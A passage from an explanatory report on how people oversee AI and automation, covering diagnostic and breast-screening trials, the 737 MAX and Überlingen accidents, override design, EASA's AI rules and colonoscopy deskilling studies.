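- **A narrow task.** Participants had no patient to examine and little other clinical information. More than a third of them were still students.

### Why other trials look more encouraging

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also compared having the AI go first with having the human go first, but used a good AI. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In both procedures, the system could then set out where the doctor and AI agreed and disagreed and critique each diagnosis, and the doctor could discuss this comparison before submitting a final answer.

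Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its assessment first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two procedures could be due to chance, because the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

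Physicians also took longer when they judged first, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI went first. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions, the human-first average was 723 seconds. A loan officer who reviews 20 files of similar length a day would therefore spend about 20 to 30 more minutes on them.

The trial also showed that a doctor's answers can influence the AI's. Doctors in the human-first group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the human-first cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first ones. Telling the AI to disregard the doctor's answers did not always work. A hospital can avoid this influence by running the model on the case alone and comparing the two opinions afterwards, which takes no extra staff time.

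*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) tested a procedure that added a warning without changing the order of the steps. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation.

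Three language models set the light's colour by rating their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light would be red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange otherwise. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

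A red light gives a doctor a reason to doubt a particular answer, which Schlicker's participants lacked, and it does not require a second doctor. But the researchers had written the errors into the text, and other models may detect such errors more easily than those a model makes on its own. If all three models make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

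| | Heart sounds | Written cases, order varied | Written cases, warnings varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Normal or abnormal | Diagnoses, evidence and next steps | Diagnoses, evidence and next steps |
| Quality of the AI | 90% right, falling to 0% | 87% score alone | Errors planted in three cases of six |
| Outcome measured | Share of sounds classified correctly | Graded score for reasoning | Graded score for reasoning |
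| Main result | 52% human first, 65% AI first in the last block | 82% human first, 85% AI first | 7.6 points higher with warnings |

The trials differ most in how deferring to the AI would affect doctors' performance. Everett's AI scored about 12 points higher than unaided doctors, so adopting its ideas usually helped. Schlicker's was worse than the doctors on 30 of the 40 recordings. The type of task also matters. A heart sound has only two possible labels, so advice either confirms the doctor's answer or replaces it, while in a written case, a doctor can add the AI's suggestion to her own list and earn points for both.

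Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, and their score rewarded good reasoning across the whole case. Their trial is therefore good evidence about the average quality of work with a strong AI, but weak evidence about whether people catch its mistakes. The nudge trial gives more direct evidence about catching mistakes, though its score also includes the three cases where the advice was sound.

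There is a reasonable case for showing doctors the AI's suggestion before they form their own view. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which diagnostic suggestions significantly improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. The dermatologists who committed to an answer and then kept 90% of their mistakes fit that pattern.

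People who judge first sometimes still change their answers when an AI disagrees. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing advice from an accurate AI. They accepted its answer in 79% of disagreements. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

### Letting the first answer count

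In Schlicker's experiment, a doctor's first answer no longer mattered once she had revised it. An institution can preserve that first answer by having someone else settle any disagreement. In British breast screening, for example, two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree, arbitration decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall.

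An AI can take the second reader's place. The first reader records a decision from the images, the AI analyses them separately, and two people arbitrate. This protects patients only if the first reader doesn't see the AI's answer. If an AI misses 15 of every 100 cancers, readers who performed like those in the NHS eye-tracking study would overlook about four of those 15 without the AI's prompts and about nine with them.

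Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this procedure on past mammograms from two London screening centres. After exclusions, the sample included 45,602 women whose later cancers were known. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. One human reader with AI did no worse than two human readers. Sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and false-alarm rates were nearly identical. Sensitivity looks low because the count included cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.

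Replacing the second reader with AI halved the initial readings on the scans the AI could handle. It also created more disagreements, and arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other, where only disagreements went to arbitration. Warren and colleagues estimated overall savings in reading time of 36% and 44%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that factor directly to their counts gives a saving of about a third at both centres, so a hospital should calculate its own saving before it reduces its staff. The AI also could not process 8.7% of the women's scans, which would still need two human readers.

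The number of arbitrations depends on how often the AI recalls women for further tests. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it recalled 6.5% of women, compared with the reader's 5.5%.

In arbitration, the pairs overruled 74% of the AI's recommendations to recall women without cancer. They also overruled it in 93 cases where the woman did have cancer or later developed it. The original screening had missed most of these cancers.

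The first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of the cancers that surfaced after screening, but only 8% to 9% remained flagged after arbitration, so most of the chance to find these cancers earlier was lost. The arbitrators often had good reason to doubt these flags. They could compare earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and in 36 of the 84 overruled cases with a known tumour location, the AI had marked the wrong place.

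The arbitrators knew which opinion came from the AI. Hiding the source would stop them from discounting or favouring an opinion because it was the AI's, but in screening, the AI's marks on the images reveal the source. A bank could hide the source more easily by sending a second loan officer two written assessments in the same format.

If a programme can afford it, it can keep both human readers and add the AI as an extra check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it.

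*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* gives an idea of how much time additional human review takes. In live use, an AI flagged 1,345 scans, or 12.4%, for an extra review. Senior readers dismissed most of them, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. About 90% of these reviews took no longer than a routine reading of 59 seconds, so senior readers spent roughly 22 hours in total, or two hours per cancer found. A stricter setting would have flagged 896 scans and still found ten of the 11 cancers, so finding the last one took about seven more hours of reading.

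### Sending the second reader where the risk is

Human attention can also follow the risk. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

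1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that score 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.
3. The radiologists can see the score from the start, but the AI's marks on the image stay hidden until the end of the reading.
4. The software flags the highest-risk 1% or so, and radiologists recall these women unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
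5. Radiologists can refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

Radiologists see the AI's overall risk score before they read the scan, but they look for suspected tumours themselves before seeing where the AI located them. Hernström and colleagues showed the score early so that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

Radiologists in the AI group performed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 under standard double reading. They held 65 more consensus meetings, which is little extra work compared with the readings saved. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it.

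The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the new procedure was no more than 20% worse, the margin set in advance.

Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited from the gain in sensitivity. Two randomly assigned groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. Apart from chance, the remaining 65 are probably cancers that would have appeared after the two-year follow-up or would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but invasive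 cancers of the lowest grade rose from 67 to 100.

The trial also provides little evidence on whether radiologists catch the AI's errors. They were willing to reject its alarms, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group. But missed cancers are a different kind of error, because when the AI gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, the procedure removes the second reader and encourages the first to be less suspicious. Extra cancers found with the AI's help in other scans could outweigh these misses in the total.

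The results show that the whole procedure works with this AI, on images from one manufacturer's machines, read mostly by experienced specialists. The AI did not break down during the trial, so the results do not show what would happen if a software update made the scores unreliable. A clinic that adopts the procedure should therefore send a random sample of low-risk scans to two readers who cannot see the score. Seeded errors, which are known wrong recommendations inserted as a test, could measure the readers' vigilance more directly.

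### Matching the procedure to the decision

The costs below come from the medical studies, so they are only a starting point for other fields. No trial has compared all the procedures, so the last column is a judgment based on how each one works.

| Procedure | Cost in time and staff | Decisions it fits |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | One person, about 10.5 minutes per written case | Open-ended, reversible work where the main danger is overlooking a possibility |
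| AI first, with a warning for each case | One person, plus several model runs | Written advice that arrives too fast for a full independent answer |
| Human first | One person, 1 to 1.5 minutes more per written case | Costly single decisions where the person has evidence that the AI lacks |
| Two people, with arbitration | Two readings of every case, and a pair to arbitrate 4% to 11% of them | Serious decisions for which nobody has tested an AI locally |
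| AI as second reader, with human arbitration | Half the initial readings, but 22% to 142% more arbitrations | High-volume yes-or-no decisions that two people now make |
| Two people, with AI as an extra check | No saving, and another look at 8% to 12% of cases | Decisions where a miss is far worse than a false alarm |
| Routing by risk | 44% fewer readings | High-volume work where most cases are clear and the outcomes eventually become known |

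A bank could combine several of these procedures. One officer could decide on small loans with the AI's recommendation in view, because a mistake costs little and repayments soon show how well the model is doing. For a large loan, the officer would record a decision and her main reason after the interview, before seeing the AI's recommendation. If her decision differed from the AI's, a second officer would receive both assessments without knowing which came from the AI.

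The first officer should not be able to withdraw her recorded answer once she has seen the AI's. She could add a comment if the AI's answer included something she had missed, but the disagreement would still go to her colleague. On large loans where the officer and the AI agree, the procedure would add only the minute or so it takes to record an answer. The main expense would be the second officer's time, which the bank can estimate by running the AI on last year's files and counting how often its answers differ from the officers' decisions.

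## What makes an override usable when time is short?

A pilot who disagrees with an automated system may have less than a minute to act, with several alarms sounding, while a loan officer who disagrees with an AI can send the file to a colleague and wait for an answer. Pilots have long had the authority to overrule automation, and accident investigators have recorded in unusual detail what happened when pilots tried.

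The two systems in the accidents below are conventional automation, not AI, and neither learned from data. One moved part of an aircraft's tail when a sensor reading passed a threshold. The other uses fixed rules to work out whether two converging aircraft should climb or descend. The lessons about how long people take to notice a fault, find its cause and act, and about what condition the machine is in after they stop it, also apply to AI. The lessons about testing apply less well. Engineers can list many of the ways a fixed-rule system might fail, but EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, warns that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be difficult to describe fully.

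### The 737 MAX and the override that wore off

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they pushed the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to the US accident investigator's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), MCAS came on when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. One faulty sensor was enough to trigger it.

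Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to follow the procedure for a "runaway stabilizer":

1. Hold the control column firmly.
2. Disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, if they are on.
3. Move two switches between the seats to CUTOUT.
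4. Trim the aircraft by hand.

The cutout switches disconnected the pilots' own electric trim as well as the automatic trim. They also left the stabilizer where it was, so a crew that used them late still had to fly a badly trimmed aircraft.

Before the first accident, pilots did not know MCAS existed. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, calls it an undisclosed system. According to Flying magazine, Boeing left MCAS out of pilot training because it assumed crews would recognise a malfunction as ordinary runaway trim, which they already knew how to handle.

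Three crews met the malfunction. The first, flying a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down. The captain moved the switches to CUTOUT, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. He moved them to CUTOUT again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he told an engineer about a warning light and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings, but KNKT found that the written defect entry was incomplete and that nobody fixed the fault.

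The same aircraft took off the next morning with a different crew. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. That set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings no longer matched the first officer's. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew kept countering it with electric trim, but did not fully counter the last few inputs. All 189 people on board died.

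Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive describing the symptoms and telling pilots to leave the switches in CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same fault. They discussed the cutout switches and, based on flight recorder data, appear to have used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact the recorder shows two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later the nose went down automatically again. All 157 people on board died.

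#### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on pilots to contain an MCAS failure. It assumed they would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it by using the controls normally, act immediately to relieve the heavy control forces, and follow memorised procedures, all without exceptional skill or strength. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. On this basis it classed the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

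Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabilizer move, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop, without a stick shaker or disagreeing instruments. They had one clear failure to diagnose, while the airline crews had to pick it out from several alarms that seemed to point to different problems. The NTSB found that all three crews responded differently, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

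A safety assessment that depends on human intervention has to work for ordinary crews on a bad day, and one success in three is a poor record. The first crew's success in saving their aircraft could suggest that the override was usable and that the others used it badly. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, notes that the Indonesian investigators also found pilot errors and maintenance failings. The NTSB did not try to settle this, and said its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the pilots had causal power because the switches worked, but their epistemic access was much weaker because they had to work out under pressure which procedure applied.

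### Überlingen and the case for obeying the machine

The opposite mistake killed 71 people on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided over southern Germany. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) is the official German account.

Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft with TCAS come dangerously close, their units coordinate and give each crew a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The 757's crew followed their advisory, but the Tupolev's crew did not, according to SKYbrary's *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*.

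The 757's advisory was to descend and the Tupolev's was to climb. But a controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, had already told the Tupolev to descend. In the BFU's reconstruction of the last minute, one of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS "says 'climb'", and another answered, "He is guiding us down." The two aircraft, which had both been flying at 36,000 feet, collided at 34,890 feet, about 50 seconds after the first traffic alert.

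The Tupolev's crew followed a controller who had less relevant information than TCAS did, though many people would consider it safer to trust a human expert with a radar screen than a machine. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the crew never told the controller about their TCAS advisory, so he could not know that he was contradicting it.

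The rules had not made clear what they should do either. Albright (2012), in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, notes that US regulations put TCAS ahead of the controller, but the international rules at the time did not specify which took priority. He describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller's instruction also conflicted with a correct advisory. By his account, the pilots saw each other and the two aircraft, carrying 677 people, passed 35 feet apart. Despite this warning, the aviation industry still had not settled which instruction pilots should follow when the Überlingen collision happened 17 months later.

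#### One procedure, with few exceptions

Pilots must now follow the advisory, even if a controller has told them to do something else. The BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, called TCAS "a last line of defence" whose design allows no procedure after an advisory except following it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, allows exceptions only for fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

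The exception covers dangers other than a midair collision. A crew has good reason to disobey TCAS to avoid flying into a mountain, but not simply because it prefers the controller's view of the traffic, since TCAS exists for when the controller has already failed to keep the aircraft separated.

This is a large restriction on human judgment, and coordination is the best justification for it. When a loan officer wrongly overrides an AI, she spoils one decision. When a pilot does the opposite of a coordinated advisory, she also spoils the other crew's correct response. Suppose each crew independently does the opposite of its advisory with probability q. The two aircraft then move in the same vertical direction whenever exactly one crew disobeys, which has probability

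2q(1 − q)

If q is 5%, this happens in 9.5% of encounters. Not all of these would end in a collision, but each removes the separation that the advisories were meant to create. To override safely, a pilot would have to know what the other crew was about to do, and she has no time to ask.

Pilots who obey correct advisories will also obey a wrong one, so the system's makers and regulators have to find its errors before it flies and through incident reports afterwards. They can do this well only for a narrow task that they can test thoroughly.

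TCAS is therefore a weak precedent for obeying AI advisors in general. MCAS wasn't coordinating with anything outside the aircraft, so a pilot who stopped it didn't disrupt anyone else's plan. The same is true of overriding most loan decisions and diagnoses. Ambulance dispatch is closer to TCAS. If an AI assigns one ambulance to each of two emergencies and one driver switches to the other, one patient gets two ambulances and the other gets none. A health service could reasonably forbid drivers to switch calls on their own but let a dispatcher who can see every vehicle change the plan.

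### Designing the override

Let T be the time from the first sign of trouble to the point when it is too late to prevent harm. An override works only if

n + d + a + r < T

where n is the time it takes someone to notice, d the time to diagnose the problem and decide, a the time to operate the control, and r the time the situation takes to recover.

Suppose an AI adjusts a drip that keeps a patient's blood pressure up, and a bad setting causes lasting harm after five minutes. A nurse notices the alarms after one minute. She needs two minutes to work out which of the four matters and another minute to reach the pump and change the setting. The patient's blood pressure then takes two minutes to recover. That adds up to six minutes, so the patient suffers lasting harm even though the nurse did nothing wrong. A bigger stop button might save a few seconds. A single alert reading "drip rate too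 low, bed 4" could cut the diagnosis from two minutes to 30 seconds, and the total to four and a half minutes.

If no redesign can bring the total below T, the human override offers no real protection. The hospital then has to limit what the AI can do without approval, add an automatic safeguard, or test the system to the standard it would require if no nurse were there.

Staff also have to know in advance **whose instruction takes priority**. At Überlingen, the crew had to decide this during the emergency. The hospital should write down whether the nurse follows the AI, the standing protocol or the doctor on the phone, and list the exceptions. Everyone who can give an instruction should also be able to see what the AI has recommended. The Zurich controller could not see the collision-avoidance system's instructions to the crew.

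The control has to be within reach, and its effect should last until the person cancels it. The MAX's trim switches were under the pilots' thumbs but gave them only a few seconds of relief. The cutout switches had a lasting effect, but they also disabled the electric trim, which the crew might still want. Staff will hesitate to use a stop control that also takes away a useful tool, and may turn the system back on to get the tool back. On the drip, stopping the AI should not lock the keypad.

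Warnings have to direct attention to the most urgent action. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response. It compares the Boeing 737 MAX crews with the crew of Air France 447, who in 2009 faced a succession of failure messages that did not lead them to the cause. It asked the FAA to develop standards for tools that help pilots distinguish the main failure from its side effects. AI can make this harder because a model may produce a wrong answer without setting off any alarm, and overriding it can then take longer than the time available.

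How a system behaves after disengagement needs as much thought as the button that disengages it. An aircraft in flight can't safely be switched off, and neither can a drip that is keeping someone alive. The hospital could have the pump return to the last rate a clinician set and show that rate on the screen. Trading firms have a similar problem when a kill switch leaves them with open positions.

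People need to rehearse an override without warning and with all the alarms a real fault would set off. Rehearsals also test whether the override is realistic, but proving that it is reliable takes many of them. If all 30 crews in a test succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 crews with no failures. A manufacturer therefore can't easily demonstrate that pilots will contain a dangerous fault nearly every time, and it is safer to make the fault less dangerous, as Boeing later did by redesigning the sensor inputs to MCAS.

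A successful override is also evidence of a fault. The first Lion Air crew had found that the aircraft could push its own nose down and that switching off the electric trim would stop it, yet the next crew took off without knowing this. If a nurse has to stop an AI-controlled drip, the hospital should take the AI out of use on that pump until someone has explained why the override was needed.

### What European aviation rules say about human authority

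EASA classifies aviation AI by how it shares work with people.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Collects and analyses information without any link to a decision | Has no direct contact with the AI |
| 1: assistance | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Makes the decision |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Oversees the AI and can step in |
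| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | May be somewhere else, or not involved during the operation |

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Level 1 is split into 1A, for general assistance, and 1B, for help with decisions. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system, seems to belong in 1B. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, insists that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That is plausible when a crew has 20 minutes to choose a diversion airport, but a crew with 30 seconds left would have little time to compare options.

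The levels describe who acts, which is not always who has real authority. TCAS isn't AI, but if it were, it would look like Level 1, because it gives advice and a pilot flies the manoeuvre. Yet the pilot has almost no discretion. MCAS would look more like Level 2, because it acted automatically and left the crew to intervene. A regulator that knows only the level still has to ask how much freedom and time the person has.

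EASA has begun to turn this scheme into rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, responds to the EU's AI Act with general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The public could comment until 10 March 2026. In September Ryan reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses, so the specifications were still a proposal.

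Concept Paper Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026, also as a draft, with comments due by 12 August. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and on symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers Level 3. EASA says this opens the way to operations where the human user is "either remotely present, or not present". A cockpit switch would not work for these operations, so designers have to decide what the system does when the remote operator does not respond or the connection fails.

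Although concept papers are guidance, EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) states that the agency was already applying its first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design.

EASA's general position on human authority is better than a simple demand for a person in the loop, which it says "is not enough". It wants the person to have a workable role that covers training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It also suggests that national regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. Asking this would have exposed the weakness of Boeing's assumptions about MCAS, provided the regulator had insisted on a test with all the alarms.

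Another of EASA's principles is that a tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a standard that matches the risk. This gives organisations an incentive to claim that their staff check everything, so a regulator would need evidence that the checks happen and that staff have time for them.

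EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. It had not been published by September, so there was no text on human authority to assess. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for the work, lists the regulations EASA intends to amend, including those on air operations, aircrew and air traffic controller licensing. These regulations are the natural place to settle whose instruction prevails when a pilot, a controller and an AI disagree, and how often crews must practise taking over.

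## Do people lose the skill to decide without AI?

How often crews should practise taking over depends on how quickly the ability fades. Bainbridge's warning about operators who get no practice now also applies to doctors and analysts who work with AI. Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word only for skills that people once had. It describes deskilling as fairly simple to repair in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced.

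Two other problems can look like skill loss. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never have learned the skill, a problem that the European Society for Organ Transplantation's *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* calls "never-skilling". An expert may also keep the skill but make less effort because the AI usually catches what she misses, in which case she needs motivation more than retraining.

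A study can tell these problems apart if it tests people without AI at the right moments. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Unaided test | Lost skill | Skill never learned | Reduced effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any AI use | Good | Poor | Good |
| On AI-free cases, while AI is in regular use | Worse | Improves more slowly than among people training without AI | Worse |
| Just after the AI's removal | Still worse | Still behind | Recovers almost at once |
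| After weeks of unaided practice | Recovers | Catches up, perhaps slowly | Little further change |

The best design would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, and test both groups unaided before, during and after. Researchers need the group without AI to know how performance would have changed anyway. The study would also record effort, such as how long a doctor spends looking, and pay some participants for accuracy, because doctors whose performance recovers when they are paid have not lost the skill.

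Most of the randomised evidence comes from short learning tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI did worse than those who had never had it, and gave up more often. Adults are unlikely to forget arithmetic during one experiment, so this looks more like reduced effort than lost skill.

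*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises experiments that fit the second explanation better. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse unaided than students who practised without it, though a version that guided students like a tutor largely prevented this harm. Programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those who didn't. Another experiment found neither harm nor benefit once the AI help ended, and none of these experiments establishes a lasting loss of skill.

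### Three colonoscopy studies

The most discussed evidence on working experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021, on some days but not others. It compares 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done on AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

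Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged, with 31% lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

A change in the patients may explain some of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the unaided patients, so they could adjust only partly for the change. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the colon. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important because inspection time could strongly affect detection.

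The doctors' detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than their rate without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI had lowered the doctors' unaided performance, and that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate AI's benefit by comparing AI-assisted doctors with unaided doctors whose skills have declined. But detection would also have fallen, both with and without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

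The study's secondary outcomes are only weak evidence against skill loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats critics' common objection that these outcomes did not fall significantly, and considers this hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. But the average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, but there were so few that the data could not rule out a fall of nearly half.

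A better objection is that the researchers themselves thought such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. They said so to argue that the passage of time did not distort the comparison, but it is also a reason to doubt that three months of part-time AI use eroded those skills. They suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused without AI, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost skill.

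#### Norway: testing doctors after the AI had gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure doesn't require waiting for laboratory results, but it relies on the doctor's estimate of size and leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm.

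Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate in the last phase was almost the same as in the first (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, and the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12).

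The experienced doctors' interval rules out a fall of more than about five percentage points, but not a smaller one. The Polish interval includes falls as small as 1.6 points. A true fall of three points would therefore fit both studies, as far as their different outcomes are comparable, even though only one reported deskilling.

The Norwegian study also had no group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors' procedures in the last phase took place, on average, 17 months after those in the first. Trainees would normally improve in that time, so an unchanged result could mean that AI kept them from learning. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. AI had not raised the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

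Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Any decline may disappear once the AI is removed. They could test this with their data by comparing each doctor's first procedures after the removal with later ones. An immediate recovery would suggest that the doctors had made less effort while they had AI, and a gradual one would suggest that they were relearning a skill.

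#### Japan: working with and without AI for three years

The Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined one centre that had AI in half of its rooms from 2021 to 2023. Doctors worked both with and without it throughout, much as in Poland, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those with an initial detection rate of 25% or more improved, and the others showed no significant change.

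The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it, then tracked adenoma detection with a cumulative sum. In its simplest form, this is a running total that rises when a doctor finds an adenoma and falls when she doesn't. The rises and falls cancel out if she finds adenomas at her expected rate, so a lasting change in her skill changes the slope of the total.

The two groups of patients still differed after matching. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledge that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. They attribute the gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, because AI is unlikely to affect the detection of such large tumours. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study reassuring but notes that it included no beginners and that the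 research team included developers of the AI.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test | On AI-free days | Before AI and after its removal | In AI-free rooms |
| Period | Three months before AI and three after | November 2021 to June 2025 | Three years |
| Outcome | Procedures with an adenoma | Procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Trend in adenoma detection |
| Result | Down 6.0 points (1.6 to 10.5) | No significant change | No decline |
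| Main weakness | Different patients after AI | No group without AI | One centre, with no group of doctors who never used AI |

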